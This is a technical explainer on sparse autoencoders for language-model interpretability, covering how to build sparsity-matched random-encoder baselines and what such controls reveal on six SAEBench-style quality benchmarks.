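# Random-encoder baselines for sparse autoencoders: what controls matched for sparsity can and cannot show about learned features

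## Sparse autoencoders, their benchmarks, and the need for a control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to make those states readable. It turns each state into a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. A random-encoder baseline helps test this. The researcher sets the weights of the encoder, the part of the SAE that picks the active units, to random numbers, keeps the same number of units and the same share of them active, and reruns the usual benchmarks. If the scores barely change, they are poor evidence of what the SAE learned.

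### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, and the numbers in these vectors are its activations. The vector that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. It has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used throughout this literature.

The obvious way to read such a vector, one entry or neuron at a time, works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a tiny language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

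The leading explanation is superposition. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activation space, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. There is a price. As the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so once features outnumber dimensions some of them must overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others. The network can live with this interference as long as only a few features are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

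x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation vector, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero for any given token. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. SAEs start from the hypothesis.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE tries to find the sum above from activations alone. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

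z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE's code. For each latent, the encoder multiplies x by the latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and adds a bias to get the pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero. A latent fires on a token if its activation is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction (a column of W_dec). The decoder adds up the decoder directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by its latent's activation, to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

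The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent's encoder and decoder directions need not match, and a researcher can randomize either the encoder or the decoder while leaving the other unchanged.

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The loss uses no labels and has no term for meaning. A fundamental premise of the method, according to Korznikov and colleagues, is that training for reconstruction and sparsity will produce decoder directions close to the model's true features. The rest of the field's measurement problem follows from relying on this assumption.

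Researchers have four common ways of making z sparse. The original one sets σ to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and uses the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations in z. This is easy to train, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that the L1 penalty reduces the size of activations as well as their number, so latents that should fire do so too weakly. The penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction, by scaling the encoder down and the decoder up to compensate, so researchers usually require decoder directions to have length one.

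*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) introduced TopK to language-model SAEs. TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch.

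JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own threshold θ. It sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty is the number of latents that fire. Because this number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, it provides no signal for ordinary gradient training, so the method uses an estimated slope for pre-activations close to the threshold.

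That count, averaged over tokens, is L0, the quantity that a random control has to match. The table gives the pre-activations of an invented SAE with five latents on three tokens, followed by the number of latents that fire under each rule.

| Token | Pre-activations | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | BatchTopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.2, −1.0, 1.4, 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
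| B | 0.1, −0.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.2, 1.8, 0.4, −0.7, 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| L0 | | 3.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the rules reach the same L0 of 2, but of these only TopK activates the same number of latents on every token. Raising the JumpReLU threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 removes token B's only active latent, which lowers L0 to 1.67. The threshold therefore controls L0, and does so equally well for an encoder whose directions are meaningless.

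Real SAEs are far wider and, proportionally, far sparser. One widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125, so fewer than 1% fire on a typical token.

### Why benchmarks stand in for the truth

Checking an SAE is simple on artificial data, where the true features are known. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built vectors from known feature directions, trained an SAE on them, and measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest decoder direction. With the right sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely. They could not make this comparison when they moved on to a small language model, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Instead, they relied on indirect signs, such as latents that never fire or agreement between SAEs of different sizes.

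Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. They relied on a mix of manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction error and toy models.

Reconstruction error is the natural candidate for such a number, since training minimizes it, but a code can have a low error at a low L0 and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, which could assign one latent to every possible activation vector and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. The problem also arises in practice. In the paper's tests, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly worse than competing designs but separated concepts better.

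They responded with a suite of eight evaluations based on what people want from an SAE. Each evaluation is a proxy that measures something a good SAE should be able to do, and researchers infer from success that the latents match real features.

### Six quality benchmarks

Some evaluations in the suite diagnose a single defect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) identifies six that measure quality more generally, including one added after the suite was published. Anyone planning a control first needs to know which half of the SAE, the encoder or the decoder, each of these evaluations uses.

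Sparse probing uses only the encoder and a set of texts with known labels, such as biographies labelled by profession. The evaluator finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with the label and texts without it, trains a linear classifier on those k activations, and reports its accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues ran 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets and focused on k = 1, which tests how well a single latent predicts the label.

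The later addition, sae-probes, also needs only the encoder. It runs the same procedure on 113 datasets and tunes the classifier's regularization by cross-validation. With more datasets, the average depends less on which tasks are included.

Autointerp, short for automated interpretability, is the last of the encoder-only benchmarks. A language model writes a description of a latent based on passages that activate it. A judge model then receives the description and 14 passages, ten picked at random and four chosen because they activate the latent, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents. The procedure closely follows one from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

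The remaining three benchmarks change the model's activations, so they depend on both the encoder and the decoder. Switching off a latent means subtracting its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, from the activation vector. If the encoder activates the latent on the right inputs but the decoder direction is wrong, the edit removes the wrong component of the vector.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that the evaluator has biased on purpose. Its training texts contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The evaluator zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and retests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

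(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where A is accuracy and the oracle is a classifier trained on profession directly. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, the oracle 90%, and zeroing the gender latents lifts the biased one to 70%, SCR is 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The evaluator trains one classifier per class, say for five professions, and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers, so latents specific to one concept score higher.

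RAVEL edits the model's activations while it runs. To make the model place Paris in Japan, the evaluator copies the values of latents chosen by a learned mask from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decodes the altered code, and puts the result back into the model. The cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, the isolation score measures whether it still gives French as the language of Paris, and the overall score is the average of the two.

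In SCR and TPP, the evaluator adds back whatever part of the vector the SAE failed to reconstruct, so only the edited latents make a difference. RAVEL omits this correction, so a poor or damaged decoder spoils the entire vector, including everything the edit was supposed to leave alone.

Chanin confirmed the split by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Scores on both probing benchmarks and autointerp stayed the same within noise, while scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL collapsed.

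### The logic of the null test

An SAE's score on sparse probing, such as 0.80, is hard to judge without a comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe on individual entries of the residual stream reached 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and that every SAE they tested did clearly better. They also ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and treated its components as latents.

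These comparisons are a fair enough test of usefulness, but they don't isolate the effect of learning, because the SAE differs from both baselines in several ways at once. Nearly all PCA components are active on every token, so their L0 is close to the dimension of the model's activation vector. The raw residual stream gives a probe 2,304 entries to choose from, while the larger SAEs have about 65,000 latents. When an SAE wins, the reason may be what it learned, its sparsity, or the number of candidates the probe could pick from.

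A control should change only one thing. If a score reflects learned structure, destroying that structure while keeping the width and L0 fixed should lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues go further and argue that if the metrics can establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than one with frozen random parts. This standard seems right, because people cite these benchmarks as evidence that latents correspond to something in the model, and a gap of one or two percentage points would be weak evidence for that.

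Width and L0 have to stay fixed because benchmark scores depend on both. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores track sparsity closely. A low L0 often helps human interpretability, whereas TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Increasing the width from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 raised autointerp scores and lowered SCR scores for most designs. A random encoder that fired three times as often as the trained SAE could score higher or lower for that reason alone.

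The control must also disrupt a part of the autoencoder that the benchmark uses. Shuffling the decoder cannot lower an autointerp score, because autointerp doesn't use the decoder, so an unchanged score reflects the benchmark's design. Randomizing the encoder is a stronger test, since all six benchmarks depend on when latents fire.

### Controls before the matched random encoder

Random baselines date from the first uses of SAEs on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared their SAE latents with random directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They set negative activations along the random directions to zero and scored 150 units of each kind with an early form of autointerp, whose score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The SAE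 latents scored much higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer.

This was effectively a random encoder, but it was not matched to the SAE for sparsity. Zeroing the negative values along a random direction leaves a unit that fires far more often than an SAE latent. The authors noted that their latents were sparser than the baselines, and thought this probably worked against the SAE in a variant of the test that used only randomly chosen passages. They also considered whether SAE latents had an unfair advantage because a latent can ignore part of the range along its direction, and reported that this did not explain the result.

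To test whether their latents reflected the language model or merely the text it had processed, Bricken and colleagues instead shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and trained a new SAE on the scrambled model's activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find interpretations for them that made much sense. From their own inspection of the latents, without a benchmark score, they concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

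In that experiment, the SAE was fully trained. Scrambling the model can help separate the model's contribution from the data's, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark would detect an SAE that had learned nothing. It also makes scores hard to compare. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR and slightly better on autointerp, but SAEs on the untrained model scored higher on TPP. They warned against reading much into that result. Classifiers on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one, so the two sets of scores had different baselines. Randomizing the SAE avoids this problem because the model, texts and labels stay the same.

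*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* (2024) used a random SAE that was close to a matched control. It had 131,072 encoder directions drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the same directions in the decoder, and a TopK rule with k = 50, roughly the average L0 of the trained Gemma SAEs in the study. The researchers made the random latents sparse partly because their procedure for sampling passages only worked with sparse latents. When they intervened on these latents, the effects on the model's output could not be explained even in late layers, where the effects of trained latents were easiest to explain.

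## Building a random encoder with the same sparsity

To build a random baseline for an SAE, researchers first have to choose what to randomize, and that choice determines which question they can answer. They have randomized the encoder, the decoder, the pairing between the two, and the underlying language model.

| Control | What stays learned | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random encoder | Nothing; one threshold reproduces the trained SAE's L0 | Does the score depend on anything beyond width and sparsity? |
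| Unmatched random weights | Nothing, and L0 can land anywhere | Does the benchmark reject an arbitrary code of arbitrary density? |
| Permuted decoder | Both halves, but not which decoder direction belongs to which latent | Does the benchmark use the decoder? |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the firing thresholds | How far can a trained decoder make up for random firing patterns? |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | How far can a trained encoder make up for random decoder directions? |
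| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, plus small movements of the decoder directions | Does a high score require decoder directions to move far from their random start? |
| SAE on a random-weight model | The whole SAE | Does the score depend on what the language model learned? |

Chanin made the first three by damaging trained SAEs. Despite its name, the matched version also has random decoder weights. Korznikov and colleagues made the frozen controls, training each one on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU. In the soft-frozen version, decoder directions may drift up to about 37 degrees from their random start (a cosine of 0.8). After every training step, the procedure pulls back any that have drifted further.

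A matched random encoder needs no training, only one pass of the language model over a few thousand tokens. It is also the only control in the table that measures a benchmark's floor at the trained SAE's sparsity, because every frozen control still learns a good deal.

### Why L0 has to match

If an encoder has random directions and a plain ReLU, about half of its latents fire on any token. At a width of 16,384, that is about 8,200 latents, compared with about 125 for the trained Gemma SAE of that width.

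A denser code can carry more information because more firing patterns are possible. If exactly 125 of 16,384 latents fire, the choice of which ones can convey at most about 1,050 bits. With 375 active latents, the maximum is about 2,570 bits. Real codes carry far less than these maximums, but a classifier given the denser code still has more information available, whether or not any latent is meaningful.

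A trained SAE's reconstruction quality and share of live latents can vary considerably with L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares JumpReLU SAEs of width 16,384 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 19 and of 38. The SAE with the higher L0 has a lower squared error (2.30 versus 2.95), raises the model's loss by less when its reconstruction is put into the model (0.28 versus 0.45), and has a larger share of live latents (52% versus 41%). The paper keeps the L0 of each of its own SAEs within 1% of its teacher SAE's L0, which is a sensible tolerance for random controls too.

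The sparsity match is easy to lose by accident. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a model trained on disease histories, calibrated its random and other sparse baselines to an early version of its SAE. It later reran part of the SAE training but kept the old baseline settings, although recalibrating them would have taken little work. The final SAE averaged 18.3 active units, roughly 30% more than the baselines' average of about 14, so the paper explicitly does not claim that the SAE is better at equal sparsity.

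L0 also changes what a trained SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, with two active on average and one of the five correlated with all the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each picked up a component of the fifth.

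This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. In a larger version, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixed latents, though many others stayed correct. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

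A random encoder's directions are the same at every L0, so none of this happens to it. The gap between a trained SAE and its control can therefore be small because the SAE has a poorly chosen L0, rather than because training in general learns little. Comparing the two at several values of L0 helps separate these explanations. Korznikov and colleagues used five values, from 80 to 320.

Even when the true features are known, no single L0 is clearly best. Chanin trained SAEs on synthetic data and found that GT-MCC, the average cosine between decoder directions and the true features matched to them, stayed high as L0 grew. But GT-F1, which measures whether latents fire on the right inputs, declined on most architectures once L0 passed an optimum.

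### Calibrating the threshold

The recipe has six steps.

1. Draw a random direction for each latent, with independent Gaussian entries, and scale it to length one.
2. Decide whether to subtract the mean activation, and which tokens to leave out.
3. Run the language model on a calibration text and compute every latent's pre-activation on every remaining token.
4. Measure the trained SAE's L0 on the same tokens and divide it by the width, which gives the target firing rate.
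5. Pool all the pre-activations and choose the threshold that this share of them exceeds.
6. Check L0 on fresh text.

With N tokens, the threshold in step 5 is the (N × L0)-th largest pre-activation. This is the BatchTopK rule applied once to the whole calibration set. If the set is too large to hold in memory, a researcher can work in batches. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this for its trained BatchTopK SAEs by averaging the smallest positive activation selected in each held-out batch. The resulting thresholds were nearly the same for three SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds (0.785, 0.783 and 0.787).

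In Chanin's case, the trained SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 124.7, so the target firing rate was 124.7 / 16,384, or 0.76%. If all pre-activations followed one Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, the threshold would be 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Real pre-activations only roughly follow this distribution, so the threshold has to come from data. Chanin tuned it on 20,000 tokens (about 328 million pre-activations) and reached an L0 of 124.5.

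A sample of 20,000 tokens is enough to estimate L0, the mean number of active latents per token. Even if the number of active latents had a standard deviation of 100 across tokens, the standard error of L0 would be about 0.7, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

The target in step 4 should be a measured L0, because the published figure can be wrong for the text being encoded. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used SAE codes to find the same item in different symbolic systems, such as one theorem written for two proof assistants, and ran a random encoder of the same width as a control. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had a nominal L0 of 114 but averaged 127.8 on the task's tokens, so a control tuned to the nominal figure would have been about 11% too sparse. The paper calibrated its control on the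 task's tokens instead and got an L0 of 122.6, which is 4% below the SAE's.

Centring, in step 2, matters because a language model's activations share a large common component, which a trained encoder can cancel. Some designs subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding, and a learned encoder bias can correct each latent separately. A random encoder with no bias, like the one Yang and colleagues used, can't make either correction. Subtracting the mean activation gives the control the same correction, since w · (x − μ) is w · x minus a constant for each latent. The control then includes something learned from data, namely the 2,304 entries of the mean for Gemma-2-2B, but this seems acceptable for a fairer comparison.

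Special tokens can distort the calibration badly. For a fixed activation vector x with d entries, the pre-activations of random unit-length directions are close to Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖x‖/√d, so the number of latents that fire on a token depends almost entirely on the length of its vector. In many models, the beginning-of-sequence token has an activation vector many times longer than those of ordinary tokens. If it is ten times as long, about 40% of the latents in Chanin's setting, or some 6,600, would fire on it. In sequences of 128 tokens, this single position would add about 50 to the mean L0. Calibration would then raise the threshold, and far fewer latents would fire on ordinary tokens than intended. The simplest rule is to exclude the same tokens that the trained SAE and the benchmark exclude.

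A single random encoder may also score unusually high or low by chance. Drawing several encoders shows how much the scores vary between them, whereas rerunning the benchmark with new seeds, as Chanin did three times for each control, measures only the benchmark's noise. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used five trained SAEs and five with random decoders, and reported separate seeds for its other random draws, such as the order of the images and the permutations.

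### What an equal mean leaves unequal

L0 is the number of active latents per token, averaged over tokens, so very different codes can have the same L0. The most serious difference is in how often each latent fires.

Suppose two latents have Gaussian pre-activations with a variance of one, but with means of +1 and −1. Offsets like these arise when a researcher skips centring, because one random direction happens to point along the common component and another against it. For the pair to have an average firing rate of 0.76%, their shared threshold must be close to 3.17, which is 2.17 standard deviations above the first latent's mean and 4.17 above the second's. The first latent then fires on about one token in 66 and the second on about one in 64,000. The second would probably never fire in 20,000 calibration tokens, even though the mean rate is exactly right.

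Smaller offsets have milder effects. With means of +0.3 and −0.3, the first latent fires five or six times as often as the second. Greater sparsity makes the imbalance worse, because the threshold moves further into the tail. At 0.094%, the firing rate in Yang and colleagues' control, means of +1 and −1 would make the first latent fire nearly 4,000 times as often as the second.

The number of active latents also varies across tokens. In Chanin's setting, if 0.76% of the latents (about 125) fire on one token, about 350 would fire on a token whose activation vector is 20% longer, and only about 20 on one whose vector is 20% shorter. The number varies in trained SAEs too, but a trained encoder can learn to respond to a vector's content, while an isotropic random encoder responds mostly to its length.

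Yang and colleagues measured both problems in their random code, which averaged 122.6 active latents per token but had a median of only 50. The half of the tokens with more active latents must therefore have averaged at least 195. On the calibration sample, 11% of the latents never fired. They attribute this to using one global threshold on anisotropic activations, which are dominated by a few directions.

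Dead latents of this kind reduce the effective width of the control. In the frozen encoders of Korznikov and colleagues, which also have random directions but learn their thresholds, only about 1% of latents were dead, against 0.1% in the fully trained SAEs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and samples, and Korznikov and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. Still, the gap between 1% and 11% suggests that the thresholds cause much of the problem. Fixing L0 exactly does not guarantee an equal share of live latents either. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two kinds of SAE with the same width, the same number of active latents and equally sparse decoder directions, but arranged the non-zero entries differently. In one comparison, 0.7% of latents were dead under one arrangement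 and 6.2% under the other.

Magnitudes depend on the activation function. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.43 standard deviations, active latents have values from 2.43 upwards and average 2.76, so the code is close to binary. A ReLU with a negative bias of the same size produces the same firing pattern, but its active values start at zero, average only 0.33, and vary much more relative to their mean. Both codes have the same L0, but sparse probing might distinguish them because it selects latents by their average activation. The random code in *TRAIL-UKB* keeps the activations with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so each unit can respond to two opposite kinds of input. It is safest to copy the activation function of the trained SAE.

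Reconstruction error is also far from matched, and it depends heavily on the choice of decoder. At Chanin's width and L0, with unit-length directions and a typical token, a random decoder that reuses the encoder's directions gives a squared error of about 0.76 times the squared length of the activation vector. If the decoder directions are a separate random draw, the output is unrelated to the input and the error rises to about 1.4 times the squared length, which is worse than outputting zero. This error affects only one of the six benchmarks, RAVEL, so a random encoder's RAVEL score partly reflects it.

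### One threshold, one per latent, or TopK

Three kinds of firing rule can give a random encoder the right mean L0. They differ in what else they control.

| Rule | Firing rate of each latent | Active latents per token | Numbers to calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform threshold | Varies with the latent's mean and variance | Varies with the length of the activation vector | 1 |
| One threshold per latent, equal rates | Equal for all latents | Varies | One per latent |
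| One threshold per latent, trained rates | Same distribution as in the trained SAE | Varies | One per latent |
| TopK | Varies with the latent's mean and variance | Exactly k | None |

Chanin used a single threshold for all latents in the random encoder, although the trained JumpReLU SAE had a separate one for each latent, ranging from 2.59 to 16.76 with a mean of 3.13. Chanin says this difference was deliberate because a random encoder has no learned feature structure that would make separate thresholds useful.

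Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that trained JumpReLU SAEs did much better at sparse probing than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high. They suspect that JumpReLU benefits from adjusting each latent's threshold separately, because different features should fire at different rates. A random encoder cannot gain in this way, because no threshold will turn a random direction into a detector for a feature such as French text.

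But a separate threshold for each latent also corrects for the mean and variance of that latent's pre-activations. Random latents differ in both because their input activations have structure, even when the encoder has none. As evidence of this, 11% of the latents in Yang and colleagues' control never fired. Chanin's reason therefore shows that separate thresholds could not help the control find features, but not that a uniform threshold is harmless.

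It is hard to say how much this affects Chanin's own control. The firing rate there was about eight times higher than in Yang and colleagues' control, so the imbalance between latents was probably milder. The bias probably favors the trained SAE, because if many latents almost never fire, a probe has fewer useful candidates to choose from and the control scores lower than a random encoder could. On some tasks, the bias could instead favor the control, if latents aligned with a dominant direction happen to track a label.

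The uniform threshold is easy to test. The researcher can set each latent's threshold separately, so that every latent fires on 0.76% of the calibration tokens, and rerun the benchmark. With 20,000 tokens, each threshold would rest on about 152 firings, so each firing rate would have a relative sampling error of about 8%. If the score barely changes, the uniform threshold was good enough.

Some latents in a trained SAE fire far more often than others, so a random encoder whose latents all fire at the same rate is not an exact match. A stricter control pairs each random latent with a different trained latent and gives it the same firing rate. This takes more data, because a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens needs about a million tokens to produce ten firings. Mendoza-Smith used a null matched on firing rates when measuring how far the latents of two SAEs overlap. Rates matter there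 because latents that fire often will coincide by chance.

Another way to match firing rates is to leave the thresholds unchanged and select latents afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues did this when they compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, with untrained copies. In both, they looked only at latents that fired less than 0.1% of the time. This works for inspecting individual latents, but not for benchmarks that use the whole code.

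TopK needs no calibration, and scaling an activation vector doesn't change which of its pre-activations are largest. It is the natural choice when the trained SAE also uses TopK. For a JumpReLU SAE, it removes the trained code's variation between tokens in the number of active latents, and latents with high mean pre-activations still crowd out the others. BatchTopK SAEs use a single global threshold after training, but a uniform threshold on the random encoder doesn't copy them exactly because they also have a learned encoder bias. A latent fires when w · x + b > τ, or equivalently when w · x > τ − b, so each latent has its own firing point.

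A uniform threshold is a reasonable default, especially after centring, but anyone who uses it should report the median L0 and the share of dead latents alongside the mean. A mean L0 of 122.6 can look like a good match even when the median is 50.

### Isotropic or covariance sampling

The recipe above draws directions isotropically, so every direction in activation space is equally likely. Korznikov and colleagues also tried sampling vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the activations' covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the activations vary along each direction. They estimated Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text and scaled the sampled vectors to length one.

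Covariance sampling concentrates the latents in the directions where the activations vary most. In a 100-dimensional space where one axis has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, the dominant axis accounts for about 0.5% of the squared length of a typical isotropic direction, but over 30% with covariance sampling. This makes pre-activations larger and more variable, but it also makes many latents respond to nearly the same thing.

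This may explain why the best sampling method depended on whether the encoder or the decoder was random. A decoder has to reproduce the activations, so it benefits from directions in which they vary, while an encoder benefits from latents that respond to different things. Korznikov and colleagues recommend covariance sampling for frozen decoders and isotropic sampling for frozen encoders and soft-frozen decoders. In one case, switching a frozen BatchTopK encoder from isotropic to covariance sampling cut its explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11. They chose the best-performing version of each control, which gives the strictest comparison for the trained SAE. Choosing after seeing the scores also favours their conclusion that random controls come close, so it helps that they report both versions.

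The two methods also test different things. For Gemma-2-2B, the covariance matrix contains about 2.7 million distinct numbers, all estimated from the model's activations, and captures the same structure that PCA finds. An encoder sampled from it therefore uses information from those activations, even though it is not trained. If a trained SAE beats an isotropic encoder, the reason might be that it has learned which directions vary most. If it also beats a covariance-sampled encoder at the same L0, that explanation becomes less likely, provided that redundancy among the latents has not severely weakened the control. Isotropic sampling is the right choice for measuring the floor, since it uses no information about the model beyond the threshold and, if the researcher centres the activations, their mean.

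## Scoring the random encoder on six benchmarks

Chanin scored one trained SAE and two damaged copies of it on all six quality benchmarks. The trained SAE is the 16,384-latent SAE from the calibration example. It comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and encodes layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One copy has a permuted decoder, and the other is the matched random encoder. Chanin turned off SAEBench's activation caching so that the three runs of each benchmark would be independent.

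The table gives the mean and spread of the three runs. Both probing benchmarks use the five best latents (k = 5), and TPP and SCR delete ten latents.

| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Permuted decoder | Matched random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
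| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

To save computation, Chanin reduced three of the benchmarks. Sparse probing used three of its eight default datasets (biographies, Amazon reviews and news topics), SCR used one of its two, and autointerp sampled 200 latents instead of 1,000. With the full settings, the same trained SAE gets 0.287 on SCR and 0.820 on autointerp, so the scores in the table are not comparable with those published elsewhere. The three SAEs can still be compared fairly with each other because they all had the same reduced settings.

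The same SAE scores 0.806 on sae-probes at k = 5 in the paper's study of reseed noise and 0.881 in this table. Chanin's list of reductions doesn't include this benchmark, and the paper doesn't otherwise explain the difference. Until someone does, the control's 0.745 should only be compared with the 0.881 from the same table.

At the full settings, the nine runs needed for this table would take roughly 20 hours. This estimate is based on Chanin's noise study, which ran those settings on four SAEs with five seeds each, took about 40 hours on an H100 GPU, and cost $30 in API fees. The estimate adjusts for RAVEL having run on only two of the four SAEs. RAVEL crashes with version 5.6.2 of the transformers library because the model's layers now return their output in a different format, but Chanin's code includes a workaround.

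### What the permuted decoder changes

For the three encoder-only benchmarks (sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp), the first two columns of the table effectively report six runs of the same experiment, and the two columns' means differ by at most 0.001.

An SAE with a useless decoder can get full marks on three of the six SAE quality benchmarks. Chanin considers this a failure of those benchmarks. How much it matters depends on how the SAE is used. Feeding latents to a classifier doesn't involve the decoder, but editing the model's behavior depends on it entirely.

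The other three scores fall sharply. Suppose a latent fires on biographies of women, and the shuffle has given it the decoder direction of a latent for semicolons. Deleting the latent subtracts the semicolon direction and leaves the information about gender in place. The biased classifier in SCR stays as biased as before, so the score is close to zero. In TPP, the edit does no more damage to the targeted classifier than to the others, so the difference between them is also close to zero.

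The two controls have the same mean on SCR, but the permuted decoder's scores vary far more between runs (0.039 compared with 0.001), probably because its latents still respond strongly to gender. Deleting ten of them moves the activation vector a fair distance in arbitrary directions, which helps the classifier in some runs and hurts it in others. Random latents respond only weakly to gender, so deleting ten of them may change almost nothing.

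### Combining the two controls

On the two probing benchmarks and autointerp, permuting the decoder doesn't change the score, but using a random encoder lowers it by 0.10 to 0.14. Since the width and L0 are the same and these scores don't depend on the decoder, the drop must come from the encoder. These benchmarks therefore measure something about when the trained latents fire.

The results for TPP, SCR and RAVEL are harder to interpret because both controls get about the same low score. On RAVEL, for example, the permuted decoder scores 0.290 and the random encoder 0.291. Evidently, a fully trained encoder provides no advantage over a random one on these benchmarks if its latents have the wrong decoder directions.

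But the matched random encoder has random decoder weights too. The permuted decoder shows that a wrong decoder is enough to cause the whole collapse, so we can't learn anything more about the random encoder itself from its low scores on these three benchmarks. Random firing patterns may or may not be just as damaging by themselves. Testing this requires a random encoder with a decoder trained to fit it, which is the frozen-encoder control of Korznikov and colleagues.

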